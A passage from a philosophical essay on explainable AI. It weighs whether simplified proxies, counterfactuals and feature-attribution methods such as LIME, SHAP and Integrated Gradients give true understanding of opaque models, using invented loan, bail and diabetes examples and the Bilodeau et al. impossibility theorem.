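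Páez's second argument is less convincing. He supports it with a passage about models that predict outcomes from data, where many models can fit the same data equally well. A proxy instead approximates a particular model, which an investigator can query. If she changes only the applicant's home ownership and resubmits the application, the lender's answer stays the same. Proxy A and proxy B are equally accurate on the hundred past applicants, but only proxy A uses features that make a difference. The existence of rival proxies shows that fidelity alone does not identify those features, but not that there is no fact about which features they are. In a forest with 384 features, though, so many may matter that any short list is partly a matter of choice.

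Even if Páez were right about both kinds, he would not have refuted Fleisher. The bat model leaves out things that make a difference, so it is not a minimal idealization in Strevens's sense, and nobody plans to put those things back. Fleisher claims that LIME can work the same way. Páez and Fleisher mostly disagree about how to classify proxies. Both think partly false models can give real understanding, and both judge a proxy largely by what people can do with it.

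### Whether understanding has to be true

Other philosophers think that understanding must be at least mostly true. Páez counts Jonathan Kvanvig and Kareem Khalifa among them. Kvanvig says idealized models give understanding only "in an honorific sense", as a university might give an honorary degree to someone who has not done the work. The view is appealing because someone who really believed that gas molecules never attract one another would be mistaken about gases, and it would be odd to call that mistake understanding.

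Elgin replies that scientists use many models they know to be inaccurate, and that they expect to replace these with better models, not with the exact truth. She borrows an example from Paul Teller. The speed of sound in air depends on temperature and pressure, which vary slightly from place to place in any real sample. To state a single speed, a physicist has to pretend that temperature and pressure are uniform. If falsehoods of this kind ruled out understanding, physicists would understand much less than they seem to.

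Yet the two sides may agree about what a user of the gas law should believe. Elgin thinks the user should conclude that the attraction between molecules is too small to matter for the question at hand, which is true, and not that there is no attraction. Someone who insists on truth can accept this and say that the understanding consists of the true conclusion, and that the false model is only a tool for reaching it. Elgin counts the model itself as part of the understanding. On either view, an applicant can rely on the same conclusions from proxy A.

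*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes up a problem from Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz. A completely accurate account of a large neural network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, so a readable account has to be partly false. Oh proposes a compromise called "bounded factivity", in which an explanation should be true within limits that its users openly acknowledge. Oh suggests stating where the simplification holds and then testing the predictions that follow from it.

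Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the most accurate network relied on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells. The two were significantly closer together in people with diabetes, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass. This is good evidence that an imperfect explanation can suggest a true hypothesis about the disease, but much weaker evidence that the explanation described the network correctly. The researchers confirmed the hypothesis by measuring tissue, and a wrong account of the network could have led them to make the same measurement.

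Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet. When the conclusions are about a target model, specifying a domain, a class of questions and an error rate would provide such criteria. The claim that a proxy's approvals are correct for every applicant while the lender keeps its current model is easier to test than the claim that the proxy is approximately true. Oh also replies to Rudin that readable models are themselves simplifications of the world. That is true, but someone who uses a proxy to learn about the world relies on two simplifications, the proxy and the model it approximates.

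### Mistaking which feature is on display

Even a proxy with harmless distortions can mislead a reader who misjudges which of its features to attribute to the target. *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (Mann, 2024) applies Elgin's theory to image classifiers. Some methods explain what a classifier counts as a robin by showing typical photographs from that class. Each photograph has many features, and a reader who knows birds will assume that the red breast matters. The classifier may instead rely on a watermark or a background that many robin photographs share. The reader could then wrongly predict how it will label the next photograph, even though the examples contained the feature it uses.

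Mann compares such photographs with the drawings in a field guide. A photograph may show an unusual bird surrounded by leaves and other birds, while the artist draws a typical bird, omits the clutter and sometimes adds arrows pointing to the important markings. She calls examples like the photograph *samples* and examples like the drawing *exemplars*, and finds that most methods for explaining image classifiers produce samples.

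Highlighting part of a photograph, as LIME does, is of limited help because the program may use only the highlighted region's colour, texture or shape. Highlighting a region also cannot show that the program responds to the brightness or contrast of the whole image. Another technique generates an artificial image to which the program responds as strongly as possible. This removes many irrelevant features, but the results can look so strange that people struggle to relate them to real photographs. Making the images look more natural brings irrelevant features back. Mann discusses what readers could misinterpret but does not test how often they do.

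Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the highlighted region was very informative. A program appeared to be good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME highlighted the snow in the background and not the animals. The highlighting alone doesn't show whether the program treats snow as a sign of a wolf, as a reader would naturally conclude, or responds to any large white area or to a bright lower half of the picture. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how the program would label a wolf on sand or a husky in front of a white wall.

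Kvanvig and Khalifa could accept LIME's linear model as a tool, even if it misdescribes how the program works, provided that people draw true conclusions about the program from it. Rudin could agree, since false conclusions are what she fears most from proxies. None of the philosophers who defend idealized models would excuse a false prediction about the husky just because all models simplify. A reader who blames the snow for the program's answer can test that conclusion by putting snow behind a husky and submitting the picture again.

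## What counts as a good reason for highlighting a feature

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the modellers let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated the share of pollution from farms and understated the share from motorways, and the shortcut later had to be removed. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this shortcut with the ideal gas law, which is also false but which nobody wants to withdraw. A critic of the nitrogen model can accept simplification in general and still object that this one changed the answer to the question people wanted the model to settle, which was who pollutes.

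Someone who decides which features a proxy will highlight makes the same sort of choice, and users can ask her to defend it. She could offer four kinds of reason:

1. Changing the feature changes the target's output.
2. The feature bears on a question that the intended user has to answer.
3. Tests on people like that user show that they read the explanation correctly.
4. The explanation comes with a statement of where it fails, in terms that the user can apply.

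Effects and relevance are reasons to highlight particular features. Readability and disclosure concern the explanation as a whole, but they also affect which features it should include, since a feature that most readers misunderstand may do more harm than good.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes how developers can check that a highlighted feature really affects the output. He was replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argued that scientists have no rational grounds for trusting an opaque model's classifications, because nobody can answer for how it reached them. Peters pointed out that human experts are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and mention her training and her record, but she can't give a full account of what went on in her head. He thinks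 developers can earn similar trust, and lists six checks:

- apply LIME to different models trained on the same data and compare the explanations;
- see whether different explanation methods highlight similar features;
- mask the highlighted features and see whether the model performs worse;
- change chosen features to create counterfactual cases, or model the causal relationships explicitly, and see what happens to the output;
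- add noise or use different subsets of the data, and see whether the predictions and the highlighted features stay the same;
- make small changes to the highlighted features and measure how far the output moves.

Some of these are much better evidence than others. Explanation methods that agree may share a flaw, and if LIME gives different explanations for two models, the models may really use different features. A wrong explanation can also be stable. Altering a feature and resubmitting the case is a more direct test, but the investigator has to choose the alterations well. In the loan example, changing income and debt by only 1 left the refusal in place, although both matter. Masking a feature may change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy, so looking only at accuracy can be misleading.

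One feature can also hide another's effect. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has defaulted on a loan or gone bankrupt. If an applicant has done both, deleting either entry alone from her record won't change the decision. An investigator has to delete both, because testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Peters grants that no single method is foolproof and recommends using several, which is good advice as long as they can go wrong in different ways.

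### Who needs the feature, and for what

A feature can affect the output and still be of no use to the person reading the explanation. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, calls a model adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The renter who earns 40 and owes 12 might predict from proxy B that repaying 1 would not get her the loan. She would be right, because she would score 40 − 22 = 18. Proxy B is adequate in that instance, but not for what-if questions in general.

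Parker defines a type of use by who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances, so a model that represents its target very accurately can still be inadequate. For example, a set of equations may be too complex for its users to pick out what explains the result. A model can also be adequate for one purpose but not for another. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

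Páez uses a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018) to identify the purposes people have when they deal with a machine-learning model, and applies the list to the diabetes forest.

| Role | In the diabetes case | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The forest's developers and administrators | How to fix errors and improve performance |
| Operator | Whoever enters the patient's data | Whether these are the right data to enter |
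| Executor | The doctor who acts on the output | Whether a recommendation is medically sound and suits the patient |
| Decision subject | The patient | What she could change to lower her risk |
| Data subject | People whose records trained the forest | No goal listed, as they do not use the forest |
| Examiner | An auditor or safety inspector | Whether the forest is safe and uses only lawful, ethical criteria |

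Páez thinks the small diabetes tree could help everyone who uses the forest, but it would help some of them more than others. A patient wants to see features she can do something about, such as smoking and cholesterol, while an examiner may care more about age. The branch on nail infections helps a developer find a fault, but it gives a patient no sensible way to lower her risk.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a model as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purposes require. They look beyond what the audience wants. A loan applicant may only want to know how to get the loan, but a regulator may think she should also be able to contest a refusal. Sometimes the audience needs information other than how particular features affect the output. Nyrup and Robinson cite a project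 in which clinicians using a tool for detecting sepsis wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

Relevance to a purpose is not enough to justify highlighting a feature. Suppose a model predicts that a coma patient will not recover, and the only aim is to help the family tell a coherent story about it. If the family believes in astrology, a story about the stars would count as a good explanation under Nyrup and Robinson's definition. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that truth is nearly always one of the aims. Truth is always an aim for anyone who judges an explanation by whether its reader draws true conclusions about the target.

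A good reason for highlighting a feature need not be a good reason for using it in the model, though the two are easily confused. Sullivan's 2022 chapter compares two risk models that use a person's postcode, one for parole and one for cancer. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that a certain cancer is more common in her area because of an old toxic waste site. A judge who refuses parole because of the reoffending rate in a prisoner's postcode gives him a poor reason, since the prisoner wants a decision based on what he personally would do. But if the parole model does use postcodes, that is all the more reason to highlight them, because the prisoner can't object to a criterion he doesn't know about.

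### Whether readers can use what they see

Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts congestion at a road junction from traffic cameras. Investigators discover that it follows a simple rule, rating congestion as more likely when there is more activity in a certain group of pixels. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, a traffic engineer can't make sense of the rule. If they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, she can see why the rule works and ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she can predict what the model will do when the car park gets busy, but she has no idea whether to believe its predictions. The pixels affect the output in all three versions, so tests on the model alone would not distinguish them.

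Highlighting familiar features helps readers draw the right conclusions but does not guarantee that they will, as the photographs of robins showed. The only way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to test it on them, which researchers often don't do. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies.

Disclosure matters most when the reader, like the loan applicant, can't discover the limits for herself. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for data models when the people who produce them are not the people who use them. Proxies could have a similar problem, since a company that sells software for building them can't foresee every use. But the company can at least say which users, questions and cases it had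 in mind, so that others can tell when they have gone beyond them.

### What one reason can make up for

People can reasonably trade some of these things against each other. A lender might leave a minor feature out of a letter to keep it readable, as long as the letter mentions the omission. A patient's explanation can leave out her age to make room for things she can change, even if age has a larger effect on her score. Someone who uses a proxy to decide which part of a model to inspect next needs less evidence than someone who uses it to decide about parole.

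Relevance, clarity and frankness do not justify highlighting a feature that has no effect on the output if readers will assume that it has one. A letter that wrongly leads a renter to think she should buy a home is worse if it is clear, because she is more likely to act on it. True information also does not justify a presentation that leads most of its readers to a false conclusion. Disclosure helps only if the reader can apply it. An applicant can apply "rely on this only when it predicts approval", but not "this explanation is wrong in 5% of cases", because she cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

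Agreement on outputs is not a sufficient reason for highlighting a feature, as the two loan proxies show. Parker adds that a model can predict well because several large errors cancel out, and that a small change in how people use the model may stop the errors from cancelling. An expert's sense that a feature is plausible is not sufficient either, because it mostly reflects what she knows about the world. The diabetes forest, for example, relied on a pattern that no physician would have guessed.

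A tool's default settings are an even weaker reason, because somebody chose them before seeing this target. If they have worked on similar targets, that is what Parker calls indirect testing, and it gives less support the more the new target differs from the old ones.

### Sullivan's four steps

Sullivan's SIDEs framework gives researchers a four-step procedure for deciding whether a simplified explanation is a useful idealization or a deceptive one. An explanation must pass every step and keep the same purpose throughout.

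The researcher first states what the explanation is for. LIME was designed to help users trust models, but "trust" is ambiguous. A patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only if they understand the reasons for it. An explanation meant to help users understand a model has to describe more of it correctly than one meant to gain trust without understanding.

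Next, the researcher says what kind of idealization she is using and why it suits the purpose. Sullivan's working hypothesis is that explanation methods aim at the minimal kind Strevens describes, which distorts only what makes no difference.

The third step turns that ideal into a test. Sullivan considers three rules, writing b for the opaque model and e for the explanation:

- *map*: b(x) = e(x) for every input x;
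- *elimination*: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, where X is the full set of inputs;
- *prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

She objects that the map rule ignores which features the explanation highlights. Her objection holds in practice, because researchers can check whether e matches b only on a sample of inputs, usually real cases. In principle it is not quite right, because if e matched b on every possible combination of inputs, the two would respond identically to every change, and so the same features would affect both.

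The elimination rule tests the features themselves. Proxy A passes because it leaves out only home ownership, which the target doesn't use, but it fails the map rule because it refuses some people the target approves. Proxy B fails both rules because it leaves out income and debt. The elimination test has to cover every *set* of omitted features because of cases like the applicant with both a default and a bankruptcy. This makes a complete test impossible for large models. The diabetes tree leaves out at least 369 features, which form 2³⁶⁹ sets, so an investigator could only sample them. An explanation that highlights every feature would pass automatically, so the rule makes sense only if the explanation must also be the shortest list that passes.

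Sullivan thinks the prob rule may be good enough for finding bugs, but not for someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision about them.

The last step is to check how users interpret the explanation, including whether they understand its limits. An explanation can pass the earlier tests and fail this one, for example if a company picks whichever accurate explanation its customers will find most agreeable.

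She concludes that LIME and SHAP, another method that scores each feature's contribution to an output, fail at the third step. In one comparison she cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement with the target, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination. However, researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature, which she takes as a sign that the methods don't reliably satisfy the rule. Because these models were built to deceive, they show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are with ordinary models.

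Counterfactual methods report changes that would have reversed a decision. Their defenders say these explanations can't be false, because they come from the model being explained. Sullivan replies that using such a method still involves choosing which of many possible changes to report. Suppose a lender's model penalises applicants over 60. The lender could truthfully tell a 62-year-old that repaying a certain amount would get her the loan, and never mention her age. Sullivan accepts this if the lender presents it as advice, but not as the reason for the refusal. She finds that researchers often confuse the two, and test whether users understand the model when they should be testing whether users can follow the advice.

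Giving good advice also requires knowledge of the world outside the model. If the applicant repays the debt out of her savings, and the model also uses savings as an input, it may reject her again. Most methods that offer such advice are not designed to represent how one change causes another, so Sullivan judges that they fail too. She makes a possible exception for one method that estimates these causal links with probabilities.

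These verdicts depend on Sullivan's working hypothesis. A method that fails as a minimal idealization may still be reliable for a narrower purpose, as proxy A is for predicting approval. Sullivan suggests using several imperfect methods side by side, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Someone would then have to decide what to conclude when the methods conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so she thinks this approach would suit engineers better than the public.

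### When several proxies fit equally well

Someone who has followed all this advice may still find several simple proxies that match the target equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Páez thinks this is possible "because there is no known ground truth to which they must respond". But an investigator with access to the target can query it.

To choose between two rival proxies, the investigator looks for or makes up cases in which the usual relationship between their features doesn't hold, and submits them to the target. Suppose a lender's form asks for an applicant's total debt and monthly repayments, and repayments have always been 2% of the debt. A proxy that approves people with debts of at most 7,000 then gives the same answers as one that approves people with repayments of at most 140. The investigator can submit a form with a debt of 7,000 and repayments of 300, then vary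 each figure separately. If only the debt affects the decision, the proxy that uses repayments is wrong about which feature matters, however well it fits past cases.

If the lender's system rejects any form on which the figures don't match, no query can separate the two. The choice between them then makes no difference to what an applicant can correctly predict, so the lender might as well highlight whichever figure people find easier to understand. This holds only while repayments stay at 2%. If customers start borrowing on other terms, the two proxies will lead to different predictions, and at least one of them will mislead people. The applicant therefore needs to know that the explanation depends on the fixed rate.

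Queries alone can't shorten a long list of influential features. The target's behaviour determines which features are eligible to be highlighted, but as Páez argues, the choice among them depends on the people who will use the explanation.

The same problem arises for variables inside a model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender and the Spanish has to, so the translation is acceptable, but the model may have assumed that doctors are men. Investigators find a neuron, one of the model's internal variables, that makes it choose "el". In the imagined training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so sentences like those can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors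 or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from profession.

The extra sentence that Lee and colleagues use is about a doctor who is a man, so a response to it could mean that the neuron tracks either gender or profession. To tell which, the investigators need sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not. If the neuron responds to "The nurse is a man" but not to "The doctor is a woman", it tracks gender, and the opposite pattern would mean it tracks profession.

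Even if the neuron tracks gender, the model could still be biased. The neuron was active for a sentence that does not mention gender, so something else must have led the model to treat the doctor as a man. The cause could be the word "doctor" or a general tendency to use the masculine, and trying other professions in the same sentence would help show which.

An internal feature, too, may be valid only for some kinds of text. Lee and colleagues also describe a real failure of this kind. Researchers had used chat-style text to identify a feature linked to a language model's refusals, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

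### A rival model is not an explanation

One of Páez's examples of a simple proxy is the bail checklist that did as well as a random forest with 64 features. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, built it from the records of people charged with nonviolent offences. It adds up points as follows:

| Age | Points | Previous failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
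| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

If judges released everyone who scored below 10.5, they would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% they released at the time. Jung and colleagues estimate that the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. They had to estimate the change because nobody knows what defendants would have done if the judge had decided differently.

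Jung and colleagues fitted both the checklist and the forest to whether released defendants came to court. They did not train the checklist on the forest's outputs, so it is not a proxy for the forest, despite Páez's label. It is an alternative to the forest, and a good reason not to use the forest at all. But it does not show that the forest relies mainly on age and missed court dates, because two models can recommend release for the same share of defendants, with the same share failing to appear, and still select different people. For example, the checklist gives any two 20-year-olds with one missed court date 14 points each and recommends bail for both. The forest also has 49 features describing the charges, so it might recommend release for only one of the two.

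A theorem in the same paper shows how much room there is for such differences. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose that the full model's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread, and that simplifying the model adds random, normally distributed noise. Then

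AUC(simple) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC(full)) / √(1 + γ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within a group. If the full model has an AUC of 0.92 and γ is 1, the simple model's AUC is about 0.84. Yet half of the variation in its scores within each group is then noise. A simple model can therefore predict outcomes fairly well while giving many individuals quite different scores from the full model.

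Jung and colleagues also tried their method on 22 other datasets. Rules with at most five features had an average AUC of 87%, compared with 92% for random forests that used all the features (38 on average). These results are encouraging for anyone who would rather use a simple model in the first place. To find out whether the bail checklist also describes the forest, someone would have to change the charges on defendants' records, keep their ages and missed court dates the same, and see whether the forest's decisions change.

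## Why common feature scores can mislead about a model's behaviour

Changing records and resubmitting them takes work, and someone has to decide what to change. Many people instead use feature attribution, software that gives each feature in a case a number for its contribution to the output. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, users can't safely infer from a large positive number that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the feature doesn't matter.

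### How the two methods calculate scores

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. The method compares a case x with a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black picture. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and adds up how steeply the output of the target f responds to feature i along the way:

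IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the target's average output when the features in the set S keep the values they have in this case and the rest take values from a baseline population. A feature's score is the average change in v when that feature joins the set, over every order in which the d features could join:

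φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Lundberg and Lee's own definition draws the missing values only from people who match the case on the features in S. The most widely used software draws them from everyone, because that average is much simpler to estimate, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The two versions are known as conditional and marginal SHAP.

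For a linear model, marginal SHAP reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the invented lender applies it to the quantity its rule depends on, income minus twice the debt, and that the average past applicant earned 50 and owed 12. The applicant who earns 36 and owes 10 gets these scores:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 36 − 50 = −14 | −14 |
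| Debt | −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 | +4 |
| Home ownership | 0 | any | 0 |

Her debt gets a positive score because she owes less than the average applicant. She might conclude that repaying any of it wouldn't help, although repaying 2 would get her the loan. If the average applicant had owed 8, her debt would have scored −4, even though the lender's model and her application were the same.

The three scores add up to −10, which is her total of 16 minus the average applicant's 26. This property is called *completeness*:

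Σ φ_i = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline population, or is always x′ for Integrated Gradients. Both methods also have *linearity*, which means that if someone builds a model by combining two others, its scores combine in the same way:

φ(af + bg) = aφ(f) + bφ(g).

Completeness needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that gives the same output, say 5, whatever the input. No feature affects the output, so every feature should score zero, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 5.

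Researchers have often defended these methods by proving that only one method satisfies a given list of properties. Lundberg and Lee did this for SHAP, and Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar argument for Integrated Gradients. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness from other lists of properties in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

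Such proofs do not settle which method to use, because Integrated Gradients and the game-theory formula can disagree even on very simple models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of this rise to the first number, while the game-theory formula credits half to each. The researchers call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", but it is less subjective once someone has a specific question in mind. A score of zero for the second number fits the fact that raising it from 3 would not change the output, but it does not fit the fact that lowering it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

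### One score for opposite behaviours

If a model has only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness must give that feature the same score, which is the model's output for the case minus its output at the baseline. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the feature's score is 3 both for a model that returns 1.5x and for one that returns the smaller of 3x and 5 − x.

| Input | 1.5x | Smaller of 3x and 5 − x |
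|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (the case) | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

Both models' outputs go from 0 to 3, so the feature scores 3 in both. But raising x to 2.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The second model's output rises until x reaches 1.25 and then falls, and the score measures only the net change.

A score of zero can be just as misleading. If a model outputs the absolute value of x, its output is 1 at both the baseline −1 and the input 1, so the feature scores 0. But moving the input from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 0.5. Many real quantities behave roughly like this. If very low and very high blood pressure both raise a patient's predicted risk, blood pressure could score zero for a patient at one extreme when the baseline is at the other.

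Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, criticize an inference of this kind from research on clinical trials, in which researchers took a score near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the result. Effects can also cancel in another way when there are several criteria. If adding a criterion improves the result by 1 when it is the only one, and worsens the result by 1 when a second criterion is already in use, its score is the average of these effects, zero. Dropping it as irrelevant would change the result whether or not the trial used the second criterion.

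### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues, who released their work as a preprint in 2022 before it appeared in the journal PNAS, proved that such examples are not confined to a few odd models. They imagine a user with a hypothesis about what the target does near a given case, such as "raising this feature slightly would lower the output". She sees the scores but cannot query the target. Her rule for reading them, h, gives the probability that she accepts the hypothesis when she sees the scores φ(f). They judge the rule by how well it does on the least favourable models:

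- *sensitivity* is the lowest value of h(φ(f)) among models for which the hypothesis is true;
- *specificity* is the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) among models for which it is false.

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. The theorem concerns hypotheses about a fixed neighbourhood of the case, meaning the range of changes the user cares about, and it has two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood does not determine its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily meet this condition. And for every feature, the baseline must sometimes take values outside the neighbourhood. For Integrated Gradients, which has a single baseline, this means that the baseline must differ from the case in every feature by more than the changes in question. Then, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

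sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores and accepts the hypothesis with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever probability they use. So no way of interpreting the scores does better than guessing in the worst case.

The reason is that a model can be altered far from the case so as to change its scores without changing its behaviour nearby. Take any two models, one for which the hypothesis is true and one for which it is false. For each feature j, add to the second model a term g_j(x_j) that is zero throughout the neighbourhood and something else further away. The second model still behaves as before near the case. By linearity, its new scores are its old ones plus the scores of the added terms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both score a sum of single-feature terms one feature at a time, so by completeness the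 score of feature j changes by

g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)] = −E[g_j(X_j)].

Since the baseline sometimes falls where g_j isn't zero, we can choose g_j to make this change any size, and so give the second model the same scores as the first. The user then accepts the hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so her sensitivity is at most p and her specificity is at most 1 − p.

The step about scoring one feature at a time holds for marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove it for conditional SHAP, which can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Their result does cover common uses of marginal SHAP, including finding out what would reverse a decision and whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

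### Whether the bad cases are rare

A defender of SHAP could reply that the proof uses the worst model from an enormous class, and that real models might rarely resemble it, since nobody trains a model to have misleading scores. If nearly all lenders' models penalize debt at every level, someone who knows this can predict the effect of repaying debt quite well, and the theorem doesn't account for that knowledge.

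Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. First, they prove an average-case result in which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This is weaker than the main theorem, because guessing would be wrong half the time and because the proof assumes, without saying so, that the baseline's mean is zero. Second, they compared the methods' scores with the behaviour of models trained on eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing there too. The experiments answer the objection better, since nobody had built those models to make the methods fail. But a lender still can't use them to work out how reliable the scores are for its own model.

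The lender can find that out by measuring an error rate, as it would for a proxy. The theorem allows for a low error rate on a particular model, but it rules out relying on the scores without such a check or other knowledge of the model.

Earlier research had already given reasons for caution, including models built to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey attributes such differences to choices that users seldom see, including the baseline and the path from it to the case.

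Scores that change from one model to another are weaker evidence against a method. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the researchers retrained a network from a different random starting point, the new map of important regions had a correlation of only about 0.52 with the old one. They point out that functionally equivalent models should have similar maps, but these networks may not have been equivalent, even though all were accurate.

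*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of disagreement when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If two equally good models rely on different features from a collinear pair, a ranking that is faithful to each model must put the pair in opposite orders. It therefore can't also be stable from one model to the other, unless it leaves the pair unranked. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know which feature is important in general, but an applicant who was refused by one particular model doesn't need a ranking that also fits the others.

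Some complaints about feature scores concern the model's relation to the world rather than its behaviour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose heat from a thermometer's battery distorts its reading. A model that predicts the weather from the reading and the battery's temperature may subtract the battery's temperature to correct the reading. The battery's temperature is unrelated to the weather, but changing that input changes the model's output. Its non-zero score is therefore reasonable for someone studying the model, though it would mislead a meteorologist.

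### What a user can still infer

The theorem does not apply to someone who knows that the model is linear, because a linear model's behaviour near the case determines its behaviour everywhere else. If the loan applicant also knows the baseline, she can divide her debt's score by its difference from the average, 4 ÷ (−2), and get the weight of −2. She then knows that each unit she repays adds 2 to her total. This calculation fails only when her debt equals the average, since the score is then zero whatever the weight.

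The plain gradient, the slope of the output at the case itself, is also exempt, because it isn't complete. In the example of the two models with a score of 3, the gradients at 2 are 1.5 and −1, so they distinguish the model that rises from the one that falls. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the gradient inadequate because of how it scores a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1. Zero is the right answer to what a slight change to the input would do, and 1 is the right answer to how much output would be lost by going back to the baseline.

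Gradients are reliable only for small enough changes, and how small depends on how sharply the model bends. If its slope never changes faster than L per unit of x, the gradient gives the right direction for every change smaller than

2 |f′(x)| / L.

With a slope of 1 and an L of 4, that means any change of less than 0.5. Without a limit on L, no distance is guaranteed. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A user who asked for the slope at a point where it was −9 would conclude that the function was falling steeply, although any sizeable increase in x raises its value.

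Günther and colleagues generalize this point. They consider all the models that a user thinks possible after seeing the prediction, then remove those that don't fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, measuring complexity by how well a set's members can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and marginal SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP when the tree is shallow. A developer can also make an explanation informative by assuring the user that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case, not just at one point.

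They conclude that for complex models such explanations do not provide "any tangible information whatsoever", and doubt that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. That goes too far for some of the methods they study, such as counterfactual explanations. "If you repaid 2, you would get the loan" rules out so few models that it may not count as informative in their sense, but it is true and it answers the applicant's question. They measure how much someone learns about the model as a whole, but an applicant may need to know only one thing about it.

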